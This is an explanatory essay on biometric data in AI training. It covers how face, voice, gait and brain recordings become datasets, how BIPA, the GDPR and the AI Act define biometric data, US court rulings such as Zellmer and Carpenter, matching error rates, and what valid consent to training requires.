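# Consent, privacy and ethics of biometric data in AI training

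## How faces, voices and body signals become training data

Biometric data is data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits, such as the geometry of a face, the sound of a voice, the rhythm of a walk or the electrical activity of a brain. Laws differ on whether such data must be able to identify someone before it counts as biometric. Police in Argentina were cataloguing fingerprints by 1885, and identification long remained the main use of such measurements. Developers of artificial intelligence now collect them to train models that recognise people, imitate them, or infer their age, health, mood or relationships. To train a model, a developer runs many examples through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples.

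### A video of a person talking

Between June 2024 and May 2025, contractors for Meta, which owns Facebook, filmed pairs of people in conversation in ten US cities. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 4,065 hours of interaction, cut into videos of two to ten minutes, from 4,284 people who knowingly took part.

Recording sessions lasted one hour. Participants wore lapel microphones and were filmed in high resolution while a moderator gave them prompts, such as to recall an unfair criticism and say how it felt. All participants signed an informed consent form and were paid. If anyone gave a full name, an address or a phone number, the moderator had to make sure the passage was cut. At this stage the contractor holds the footage, and anyone who watches it learns what the participant looks and sounds like and what they chose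 to say.

Meta stored and screened over 14,000 hours of raw footage. Reviewers watched 30-second samples, a language model searched the transcripts, and a second model searched the video. Meta removed every interaction that any of these checks flagged as sensitive, which came to several hundred hours. The transcripts also made each conversation searchable by word. Such screening catches private remarks and offensive material but keeps people's faces and voices, because the dataset is meant to provide them.

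Labelling added information that the footage alone does not establish. Meta recorded how the members of each pair knew each other, for example as friends, coworkers or a couple. About 2,260 participants answered a 60-item questionnaire measuring five personality traits. For selected moments, participants described what they had been feeling, and outside annotators described what they thought the participants had felt. The annotators wrote 5,132 of these descriptions and the participants wrote 751, so a model trained on them would mostly learn how a person's feelings look to a stranger.

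Next, a neural network converts the recording into embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. Agrawal and colleagues used a network that turns each video frame of a face into 128 numbers representing its expression. At 30 frames a second, one minute of talking produces 1,800 lists. A person cannot interpret any single number on its own. A separate in-house tool scored each frame for valence (how pleasant the emotion appears) and arousal (how intense it appears). This gave Meta's developers a running estimate of mood that the participant had never supplied.

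Embeddings can contain more information than their makers need. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained small classifiers to guess four facts about a speaker using only the 192 numbers that a network computes from the speaker's voice. The table compares the classifiers' share of correct guesses with that of a baseline that guesses at random in proportion to how common each answer is.

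| Fact about the speaker | Baseline | From one utterance | From many utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age group | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession | 42% | 53% | 60% |

A single utterance is enough to identify a speaker's gender, but age predictions barely beat the baseline. The speakers were celebrities on YouTube, and nationality was used as a proxy for accent, so the results may not apply to ordinary callers. Still, accuracy on every trait except gender rose with more recordings of the same person.

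An embedding becomes a template when someone stores it to recognise the person later. A phone that unlocks by face computes a template when the owner sets up the feature. At each later attempt, it computes a new embedding, measures its distance from the template and unlocks if the distance is below a threshold. A looser threshold admits more impostors, and a stricter one locks out the owner more often. Police can run the same comparison against a database of millions to identify an unknown face.

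While training the main model, Meta's developers held the recordings and embeddings alongside it. The model uses two people's speech to generate facial expressions and body movements for one of them, gradually turning random noise into plausible motion. An added component predicts emotion from speech, choosing among three levels each for valence and arousal. It was right 51% of the time for valence and 52% for arousal, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its predictions were scored against the in-house tool's reading of the speaker's face, so these figures measure agreement between two automated systems.

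A model has to be tested on recordings it was not trained on. Agrawal and colleagues divided the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training set and the test set. Without this division, a model can score well by recognising individuals. Meta also kept about 56 further hours unpublished for future tests. QingCheng24, in *Morph A/B Speaker Classifier (VideoMAE-Base)*, reports about 99.6% accuracy at sorting Meta's participants into two behavioural types, but that test divided the clips at random. The same person could therefore appear in both sets, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on someone new.

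Meta released the dataset in June 2025. Its public announcement, *Modeling natural conversational dynamics with Seamless Interaction* (2025), states that participants "consented to the collection of their recorded conversations". According to QingCheng24, the licence bars commercial use. Anyone who downloads the dataset also holds the data, and can derive facts from it that Meta did not set out to derive.

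Other researchers soon reused Meta's recordings. For *Integrating Facial Generation into Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), a team downloaded about 180 hours and extracted a three-dimensional mesh of 5,143 points from each face, 25 times a second, to train a talking-face system. *DyaPlex* (2026) describes a model of speech and gesture that had 3,435 hours of the recordings available for training. For *Hierarchical Multimodal Interaction Reasoning for Dyadic Relationship Recognition* (2026), Tang, Dogan and colleagues trained a model to tell from a pair's behaviour whether they were strangers, acquaintances, friends, family or a couple. Averaged over the five classes, it identified 63.0% of cases correctly, against 20% by chance, and it identified 75.1% of the couples. The researchers kept clips of the same interaction together, but the same people may have appeared in both the training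 and test data, which would inflate the result. Meta's labels already included the participants' relationships, but somebody could use the model on a video of people who never told anyone how they knew each other.

### The kinds of data

Developers train three main kinds of models on faces. Recognition models match a face to a name, expression models estimate what someone feels, and generative models produce new images or animate an avatar, as Meta's model does.

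Developers use voice recordings to train systems that transcribe speech, recognise speakers or synthesise new speech. Current synthesis systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. *Emilia2* (2026) describes one training set for such systems, with 229,000 hours of audio in 41 languages drawn from podcasts, livestreams, interviews and other internet sources. For several million of its examples, software also estimated the speaker's apparent age, gender, accent and emotion.

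Voices carry signs of illness too. *SpeechDx* (2026), a set of tests for medical speech models, arranges conditions by how directly they disrupt speech, from those that disturb the mechanics of producing sound to those that disturb thought, feeling or the planning of language, and so change what a person says. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) presents a screening model that uses the acoustic properties of speech and ignores the words. If that signal is reliable, cutting private remarks out of a recording would not remove it.

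Movement can also identify people. Gait, the way a person walks, works at distances where the face is blurred. Researchers at Michigan State University combined it with face and body shape in a prototype that could identify someone from about 300 metres. Software can record typing and mouse behaviour without a camera. It logs the intervals between keystrokes or the path of the pointer, and a model learns the user's habits well enough to detect when somebody else takes over the keyboard.

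Researchers are interested in eye movement as a guide to emotion. For *egoEMOTION* (2025), 43 participants wore camera glasses and body sensors during 16 activities. Eye-tracking and head-motion features predicted emotion and personality better than the traditional physiological signals. With so few participants, the finding justifies further study but does not yet show that these signals work for the general public.

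Physiological signals come mostly from wearable devices. A watch measures heart rate by shining light into the skin and tracking how the reflection changes with each pulse. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats, whether from stress or heat. *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) surveys foundation models for these signals, which are large general models that others adapt to particular tasks. One used about 15,000 hours of heart and skin recordings, and another estimates emotion from pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature.

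Brain data usually comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Clinicians have long used EEG to confirm epilepsy, score sleep stages and look for psychiatric patterns, as *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) explains. Developers now pool these recordings to train AI models. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models trained on up to 79,910 hours of EEG from 505 datasets, with more than 60% of those hours coming from two clinical collections. The researchers tested their models on 23 tasks, including emotion, sleep staging and personal traits. The best model averaged 59% accuracy, with every class in a task counting equally.

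### Four routes into a dataset

The people in Meta's videos were paid to take part, and volunteers join laboratory studies in much the same way. Both groups are told about the recording beforehand and can refuse parts of it. Nearly half of Meta's participants did not complete the personality questionnaire.

People speak to a voice assistant, unlock a phone or wear a watch to get a service, and the company that provides it ends up with recordings that it could also train on. Similarly, a clinic records patients' brain activity to treat them, and a model developer may obtain the file years later. Companies that hold their own data can work at a larger scale than any studio. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) cites private face datasets of 500 million images at Facebook and 200 million at Google.

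Developers scrape published recordings, copying them from the web by automated means, and the people recorded may never learn of it. *About Face* (2021) traces face research's shift from photo shoots, where researchers often documented consent, to collecting images from the internet, which gave them larger and more varied datasets but made consent unmanageable. To build MS-Celeb-1M, researchers listed a million supposed celebrities, chose 100,000 of them and scraped their pictures from search engines.

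Scraping also increases the number of parties that handle each image. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces these parties for DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Someone, not necessarily the person pictured, uploads an image to a website. A nonprofit archives the site, the dataset's curators extract the image's address and caption, and a distributor offers the list for download. Each user of the dataset then downloads their own copy of the images. The curators supplied software that blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the file that specifies where to blur shows where the faces are.

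Bystanders are people captured in a recording that someone else chose to make. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) discusses two video datasets, Duke MTMC and Brainwash, whose creators were criticised for filming people without notice or consent and withdrew them in 2019. Such footage appealed to researchers who want natural behaviour partly because the subjects didn't know they were being filmed. A person in the background of a stranger's photograph can also become a bystander again when the photograph is scraped into a dataset.

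### Why the body is a special case

A person can change a stolen password within minutes, but they cannot replace their face, and they can change their voice or gait only with difficulty. A leaked biometric template can therefore remain useful to a thief for years. People also expose these features whenever they go out or answer the phone, so secrecy offers little protection. Not every signal is this permanent or exposed. Skin conductance changes from minute to minute, and brain activity cannot be read from across the street. The concern with those signals is more about what they reveal.

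A single recording can reveal several kinds of personal information. A video made to teach an avatar to nod also contains a face that a recognition system could match, a voice that a health model could screen and behaviour that suggests who is married to whom. Facts that look harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. Rahman and colleagues found that true gender, age group, accent and profession were enough to single out 39% of 72 speakers. The share would probably fall in a larger group, but the four facts would still narrow the search.

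Four sets of rules apply most directly to such recordings. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires private companies to get a person's consent through a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and gives its strictest protection to certain kinds, including biometric data used to identify a person. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and prohibits some uses. The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, protects human subjects in research that federal agencies conduct or support.

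## When a measurement of the body counts as biometric data

BIPA, the GDPR and the AI Act have different definitions of the data they cover, so the same list of numbers computed from a video can fall under one of these laws and outside another.

### The wording of the three laws

Section 10 of BIPA limits the term "biometric identifier" to a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. A company that records how Illinois residents walk or type therefore collects no biometric identifier, even if it could reliably recognise them from those records. The Act also covers "biometric information", which is information derived from a listed identifier and used to identify an individual.

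BIPA's definition excludes photographs, but software can extract a scan of face geometry from a photograph. *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026), a paper on software that estimates people's ages, reports that US courts have consistently applied BIPA to such scans, regardless of what the company intended to do with them.

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" that relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, if the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The definition doesn't list body parts, and the word "behavioural" extends it to gait and typing rhythm. Raw recordings are excluded because the data must result from technical processing. Under recital 51, one of the explanatory notes that precede the regulation's articles, a photograph becomes biometric data only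 when someone processes it by a technical means that allows unique identification. The definition covers both searching for an unknown person ("allow") and checking the identity of someone who has already given a name ("confirm").

The GDPR's strictest protection, Article 9, restricts biometric data only when an organisation processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. A company can therefore hold data that meets the Article 4 definition of biometric data but falls outside Article 9.

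Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data using the GDPR's words about technical processing and bodily characteristics, but omits the condition that the data allow or confirm a person's identification. Read literally, the definition covers the embeddings of facial expressions that Meta computed, even if nobody could recognise a participant from them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included the condition, so its removal looks deliberate.

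Recital 14 of the Act can support either reading. It ties the term to the GDPR's definition, which would bring back the identification condition. But it also mentions categorising people and recognising their emotions as possible uses of biometric data, and neither requires knowing who somebody is. The choice matters because the Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data. On the narrow reading, a system that infers stress from skin conductance might not be covered.

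### How software decides that two recordings match

When software compares a new embedding with a stored template, it treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

s = u·v / (|u||v|)

The software computes u·v by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. The similarity s is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

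Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so s = 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel out and s = 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would treat the first pair as the same person and the second pair as two people.

The threshold a developer sets determines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two recordings of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

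Marshalkin compares several official limits on matching errors. For most identity checks by the US government, the standards agency NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and recommends missing fewer than 5% of genuine matches. The EU's border system operates at one false match in 2,000 comparisons and must miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches.

These limits apply to checking one person against one template. A database search compares one person against many templates, so the expected number of false matches is the false match rate multiplied by the size of the database. At a rate of one in a million, a search against a million faces yields about one false match on average, whether or not the right person is in the database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%. At NIST's limit of one in 10,000, the same search would return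 about 100 false matches. A search among 300 people at that limit would produce a false match about 3% of the time.

The same template can therefore identify someone in a group of friends but not in a national database. None of the three laws specifies what group size or error rate a court should use to decide whether data can identify someone.

### Use, capability and purpose

Courts and scholars often conflate three tests for whether data is biometric. Under a use test, data counts if somebody has used it to identify a person. Under a capability test, it counts if somebody could use it that way. Under a purpose test, it counts if somebody processed it to identify a person, even if the attempt failed.

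Suppose a shop computes a template of every customer's face to look for known shoplifters. If a customer matches nobody on the list, her data fails the use test because the shop hasn't identified her. It passes the capability test, since the shop could recognise her next week if it kept the template, and the purpose test, since the shop scanned her to identify people. If a researcher computes the same templates only to check how varied the faces in a dataset are, the data passes the capability test but fails the purpose test. The opposite happens when a company tries to identify people with a matching algorithm that doesn't work.

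Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data partly by whether it can identify a person. Article 9, which protects special category data, covers biometric data only when it is processed to identify someone. Marshalkin recounts that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), relied on purpose in 2022 when it examined age checks by the company Yoti. The ICO concluded that the checks did not involve special category data because Yoti was not trying to identify anyone, but it did not decide whether they produced biometric data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a similar position in its 2019 guidelines on video. Under those guidelines, a system that only classifies people, for example by age or gender, and makes no templates to identify them falls outside Article 9.

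BIPA's list of identifiers does not mention purpose. Litigants in US courts have disputed whether data must be used to identify someone or only be capable of identifying them, and so far courts have favored the capability test.

### Capability in the US courts

Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an automated voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, in early 2020. He later sued, claiming that the assistant had collected his voiceprint without the consent that BIPA requires. BIPA does not define "voiceprint", so in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, decided in January 2022, Judge Charles Norgle used a legal dictionary's definition of it as a pattern that a machine makes by measuring vocal sounds to identify the speaker. He also adopted the Illinois attorney general's view that a simple recording of a voice is not a voiceprint.

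Norgle accepted that pitch, accent, age or gender cannot identify anyone on its own. He did not decide whether a combination of them could, but the experiment on celebrities' voices suggests that it sometimes can. Carpenter had claimed that the assistant measured several features of customers' voices and used them to recognise returning customers. A judge has to assume at that stage of a lawsuit that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Norgle let the case continue.

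McDonald's argued that it could have violated BIPA only if it had actually identified Carpenter by his voice. Norgle rejected this argument in a footnote, saying that a company can violate BIPA by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used to identify" someone.

No court went on to establish what the assistant measured. McDonald's (2023) argued in a later brief that its system performed speech recognition, which identifies what someone said, not speaker recognition, which identifies who said it. Carpenter agreed to drop the case that July, according to Law360's page on *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*.

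The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted the capability test in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. A Facebook feature called Tag Suggestions detected faces in new photographs, cropped and straightened them, and turned each one into a string of numbers called a face signature. It then compared the signature with the templates of the uploader's connections who had switched on face recognition. If one matched, Facebook suggested that person's name. Either way, it deleted the signature immediately.

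A lower court had ruled for Meta because getting consent from every stranger in a photograph would be impossible. Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who are not customers. Zellmer still had to show that a face signature was a biometric identifier. Nelson rejected his argument that anything on BIPA's list qualifies, whether or not it can identify a person. He reasoned that an identifier, in the ordinary meaning of the word, must identify, that everything on the list is unique to a person, and that the Act's neighbouring definitions also refer to identification. BIPA therefore does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot identify a person.

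Nelson then found that Facebook's signatures could not identify Zellmer. A Facebook product manager had stated that nobody could reverse-engineer them and that the faces of non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict age and gender, but Nelson answered that knowing someone's gender rules out only about half the population. Facebook's software had also wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

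The opinion is stronger on the statute than on the technology. Recognition software compares embeddings directly, without turning them back into faces. Tag Suggestions worked this way, and it could name a person from the same kind of signature when that person had a template on file. Facebook could not name Zellmer because it had no template of him, but anyone who had one made with the same network might have been able to. The finding is best read as being about what Facebook could do with the data it held, and Nelson limited it to the evidence in the case. He also left open whether making a signature and deleting it a moment later counts as collecting it.

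Other courts may not follow the ruling. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that federal appeals courts could end up disagreeing.

A judge has since applied the capability test in a case against Meta. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, claims that the company took her voiceprint from audio she sent through Facebook and Messenger. Meta asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge grants when the parties have no real dispute about the facts. Judge Susan Illston refused in May 2026 and unsealed the decision in June, as MLex reported in *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Illston held that it did not matter whether Meta had identified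 Delgado from her voice, because "BIPA applies if it could". The phrase comes from Nelson's opinion in *Zellmer*.

Delgado presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and had systems for matching people probabilistically. Meta answered that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a user formally submits a voice sample under their own name. Illston found that other ways of identifying a speaker would also be enough. She declined to define exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

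Meta then asked to appeal immediately. It argued that a recording does not become biometric merely because the company has the technical ability to turn it into a different kind of data, when it "did not exercise" that ability, as MLex summarised in *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). Illston refused in July, holding that *Zellmer* had already set the legal standard, as MLex reported in *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

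Meta's objection has some merit. If the ability to convert a recording were enough, every voice message would become a voiceprint as soon as the company storing it acquired speaker recognition software, which would nearly erase Norgle's distinction between recordings and voiceprints. But a court cannot consider the stored file alone, because even a perfect template cannot be used to identify anyone without something to compare it with and a name to attach. If the lack of a template helped Meta against Zellmer, the account data Meta holds should count in Delgado's favour.

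The ICO uses a narrower definition. In the guidance that Marshalkin quotes, the test is whether someone can be identified directly and accurately from the information alone, without anything else the organisation may hold. Delgado's evidence about account links would matter less under that test.

### Can an age estimator recognise anyone?

It is harder to judge whether data can identify someone when software produces that data only as an intermediate step. A network that estimates age from a photograph generates internal numbers, discards them within milliseconds and outputs only the age. Marshalkin argues that these numbers cannot identify anyone, so age estimation does not involve biometric data under Article 4(14). Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, which makes two of the 14 models in the study.

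For each model, Marshalkin averaged the internal numbers from successive layers into one embedding per photograph, then tested whether cosine similarity could tell pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people. Marshalkin set the threshold to accept 1% of the different-person pairs as matches, 100 times NIST's limit, and counted how many same-person pairs the model missed. One benchmark consists of everyday photographs of public figures, mostly from the news. Another pairs photographs of the same person taken decades apart, and a third pairs a frontal view with a profile.

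In a second experiment, Marshalkin left each network unchanged and added a small component trained on labelled faces to pick out any identity information in the network's numbers. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that five of the models missed in each experiment. ArcFace is a face recognition system, included for comparison, and Perception Encoder is a general-purpose vision model. The other three estimate age.

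| Model | Everyday photographs | With added component | Decades apart | With added component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.23% | – | 2.4% | – |
| Perception Encoder | 21% | 3% | 98% | 73% |
| Sumsub age estimator | 27% | 2% | 97% | 67% |
| FairFace | 57% | 20% | 98% | 97% |
| SSR-Net | 95% | 81% | 98% | 98% |

Without the added component, even the best age estimator missed over 100 times as many genuine pairs as ArcFace did on everyday photographs. It missed 64% of genuine pairs at NIST's limit. Marshalkin concludes that none of these models can identify people by any existing standard for biometric systems.

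Marshalkin also describes the age estimators as performing at or near chance, which is true of SSR-Net but not of Sumsub's model. If a model's numbers contained no information about identity, a threshold that accepted 1% of pairs of strangers would miss 99% of genuine pairs. Sumsub's model missed 27%. Some of its success may come from age and sex alone, since two strangers often differ in both. The photographs taken decades apart are a weak test here, because a good age estimator should produce different numbers for the same person at 20 and at 50.

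The official limits are also a debatable standard for privacy, because NIST and the EU set them to decide when a government can rely on a match. A much less accurate system could still invade someone's privacy. Suppose an employer saved the internal numbers of Sumsub's model for an office of 50 people, and the results on everyday photographs carried over. The system would recognise a returning employee about 73% of the time and wrongly match a colleague about once in every two searches. That is useless for border control but might be enough to keep a rough log of who comes and goes. Under the ICO's guidance, such a small, known group would not count, which supports Marshalkin's legal argument but gives the employees less reassurance.

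The strongest objection comes from Marshalkin's second experiment, in which the added component cut the share of everyday pairs that Sumsub's model missed from 27% to 2%. The network's numbers had contained much of the information needed to recognise people, but simple averaging had obscured it. Someone with access to those numbers could argue that they "allow" identification, as Article 4(14) requires. The improved system still fell well short of the standards. At NIST's limit, it missed 17% of the everyday pairs and 91% of those taken decades apart.

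Marshalkin replies that the network and the added component together form a new face recognition system, which nobody running an age check has built. Photographs also contain information about identity, yet recital 51 does not treat them as biometric data until someone processes them for identification. If hidden information were enough, every photograph would qualify as biometric data. Meta makes the same kind of argument about voice recordings, and it is persuasive against the claim that hidden information is sufficient by itself. The comparison with photographs is imperfect, though, because the network's numbers, unlike a photograph, have already been through technical processing. However, a rule that covered the age estimator's numbers would probably cover those of any capable vision model, since Perception Encoder improved almost as much as Sumsub's model.

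Much depends on whether the operator keeps the measurements. Marshalkin asks regulators to distinguish processing that retains no data from the storage of templates, and if an age check discards everything, the risk of later recognition is small. Under the ICO's guidance, however, information that can identify someone counts "regardless of how long it exists for". Regulators can also act without settling the definition. In July 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, declared age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops neither necessary nor proportionate, without deciding whether they processed biometric data.

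### Landmarks in sign language data

Researchers who train sign language translation models cannot simply blur the signers' faces, because facial expressions are part of the language. Many instead convert each video into landmarks, which are the coordinates of points on the body, hands and face. *YouTube-ASL* (Uthus et al., 2023) describes a dataset of about 984 hours of video from more than 2,500 signers. The researchers trained their models on a reduced set of landmarks "as a form of anonymization". This cut the number of landmarks from 532 to 85, according to *SignDATA* (Chen and Lin, 2026).

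Rust and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* that landmarks offer no meaningful privacy. Enough accurately placed points on a face are in effect a scan of face geometry, which BIPA lists as a biometric identifier. The wording of the Act supports them. Nelson stressed that Facebook's signatures did not reveal the distances between a person's features, which landmarks do record. Detailed points on the hands might similarly amount to a scan of hand geometry.

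Under *Zellmer*, a signer would also have to show that the landmarks could identify someone. Experiments suggest that they sometimes can. *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer* (2024) describes a method that keeps a person's signs but gives the moving skeleton someone else's proportions. Models that identify signers were less accurate on the altered skeletons, so the originals contained some information about identity. Sign recognition also became slightly worse. Rust and colleagues expect a similar loss of performance from using fewer facial landmarks or adding noise to them.

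It is an open question how many points a set of landmarks needs to count as a scan. The 5,143-point meshes that one team extracted from faces in Meta's conversation videos look far more like a scan than 85 points spread over a face, two hands and a body do. Movement complicates the question because a person's signing style is a behavioural characteristic. Under the GDPR, it is biometric data if it is distinctive enough to identify the signer, but BIPA's list includes nothing like it. The AI Act's text would cover the landmarks at any level of detail.

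### The internal features of a speech model

A speech model also turns a recording into internal numbers, and knowing that it was built for speech recognition rather than speaker recognition does not tell us what those numbers contain. Even if McDonald's is right that its assistant was built to extract words, the features it computed to do so might still differ between speakers. The patent for the assistant, which Norgle examined, describes an acoustic model that can output pitch, volume and duration as well as the sounds that make up words.

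Marshalkin's method would also work here. A tester could use the features from each layer to compare recordings of the same speaker and of different speakers, then measure how many same-speaker pairs the model failed to match at a fixed false match rate. The tester would have to vary the words, or the features might match because two people had said the same thing. The tester could then train an added component to see how much information about the speaker simple averaging had hidden.

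Whether a speech model's features distinguish a speaker from other people would probably depend on what the model was for. A transcription model can work with little information about who is speaking, although information about the accent may help. A voice-cloning model has to reproduce a speaker's characteristics from a short sample in new speech, so its features for that sample are much more likely to distinguish the speaker. Whether the finished model's weights also contain a voiceprint is a separate question.

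Plaintiffs are now suing over such features in US courts. Users of Apple's Siri claim that the company collected voiceprints or "biometric feature vectors" from them. An Illinois state judge has allowed them to sue as a group (Duane Morris, *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers*, 2026), but that decision does not establish that the vectors are biometric identifiers. In May 2026 a group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies, claiming that the companies built commercial voice systems from voiceprints collected without written consent (Biometric Update, *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*). If courts apply *Zellmer*, the plaintiffs will need evidence that the data extracted from their recordings could identify them.

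## What valid consent to training requires

When a recording counts as biometric data, a developer's permission to train on it often depends on the consent of the person recorded. Philosophers, working mostly on medicine, have tried to say what valid consent requires beyond a signature or a click.

### The elements of consent

Doctors did not always seek informed consent from their patients. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) quote ancient Greek advice that physicians should "conceal most things from the patient". They write that the modern doctrine gained ground after the Second World War with the Nuremberg Code, which was a response to medical atrocities. Both work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

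*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person authorises someone else to do something, with substantial understanding, intentionally, and without being controlled by others. In the second, informed consent is whatever a law or institution accepts as consent, such as a completed form. Either can occur without the other, as when a patient signs a form he cannot read, or fully understands and agrees to a treatment but never signs the form.

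This account and the debate that followed it identify six elements of valid consent. The person must receive the facts that matter to the decision (information) and understand them (understanding). Nobody else may control the choice (voluntariness). The consent covers only the uses described (specificity). The person must be able to make decisions of this kind (capacity) and to withdraw consent later (ability to revoke).

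Specificity matters because people consent to an action under a particular description, as Onora O'Neill pointed out in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003). Someone who agrees to "a recording of my voice" has not agreed to "a template that can identify me", even if a company computes the template from that recording. Canada's privacy regulator similarly treats consent to a photograph as separate from consent to a face embedding, according to the summary of its guidance in *Protecting Persona Biometric Data* (Hogenhout and Wangmo, 2025).

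No description is ever complete, so O'Neill did not conclude that a consent form should describe everything. She thought consent mattered chiefly as a protection against deception and coercion, and that people are protected if they can control how much information they receive and can withdraw permission.

*Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a difficulty specific to data. A privacy notice short enough to read leaves out details that could change someone's mind, while a notice that includes them is too long and technical for most people to follow. A company that gives more complete information can therefore leave people understanding less.

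### What BIPA and the GDPR ask for

Explicit consent is one of several grounds on which an organisation may process special category data under the GDPR, and a person gives it by an express statement. The table compares each element of explicit consent with BIPA's written release.

| Element | BIPA's written release | The GDPR's explicit consent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Written notice of the collection, its purpose and its duration | At least who is responsible, the purposes and the right to withdraw |
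| Understanding | No test | Clear and plain language, but no test |
| Voluntariness | No general test; an employer may require the release as a condition of the job | A real choice, with no penalty for refusing |
| Specificity | A specific purpose | One or more specified purposes, each open to separate agreement |
| Capacity | A legal representative may sign | A parent decides for younger children who use online services |
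| Ability to revoke | No right to withdraw, though the company must eventually delete the data | At any time, as easily as the person gave consent |

The laws differ most on how voluntary consent must be. BIPA's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment, so a worker who would lose the job by refusing can still give a valid release. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, organizations should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and regulators usually treat employment as such a case.

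Neither law requires developers to check whether people understood the notice. A developer can prove that it sent a notice and received an answer, but it would have to question people to find out how they interpreted it. Both laws therefore regulate consent in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense, without ensuring that the authorisation comes with it.

### The argument from unforeseeable use

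Many critics doubt that anyone can consent to the training of a general-purpose model, however good the form. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person validly consents to a use only if they understand it.
2. When a developer records someone, nobody can state the uses of a general model that will learn from the recording.
3. Nobody can therefore validly consent to that training.

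Pistilli and Trevelin defend a version of this argument, which they call "the scope problem". They imagine a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings to train a speech model for narrating audiobooks. The same model could produce her voice delivering hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. They conclude that the endless combinations of possible outputs make it impossible to foresee what she is agreeing to.

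Faden and Beauchamp asked that consent rest on substantial understanding, which covers the facts that would matter to the person deciding. If it required understanding every detail, nobody could consent to surgery, because patients do not know each cut the surgeon will make. The voice actor may not care which novels the model reads aloud, but she probably cares whether it can endorse a politician. The premise is plausible if it means that she must understand the kinds of use that could change her answer, and even this requirement is a problem for many developers.

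A developer can state the uses of a voice model without listing every sentence it might produce, because those sentences may serve only a few kinds of purpose. For example, a publisher can say that it will keep a model on its own computers and use it only to narrate its own books. An actor whose voice is used to train a public model needs to know that strangers will be able to make her voice say anything they type, which is easy to understand. She may well refuse once she hears this, but her decision would be informed either way.

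The premise is stronger when nobody has yet thought of the kind of use. A participant in Meta's conversation videos might have pictured an avatar learning to nod, but had little reason to expect that Tang and colleagues would train a model to identify couples. People also know little about what their recordings reveal, and few could guess that their voice carries traces of their profession.

Pistilli and Trevelin connect the argument to the wording of the GDPR. They doubt that consent to training a model can be "specific", because nobody can predict what the model will do, or "informed", because most people cannot follow how it works. Both doubts are reasonable, although a person can understand the consequences of training without understanding neural networks. They also suggest that the range of possible outputs may stop consent from being "unambiguous". This seems to misread the term, which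 concerns whether the person clearly signalled agreement, and someone can clearly agree to something very vague.

### Open-ended use within known limits

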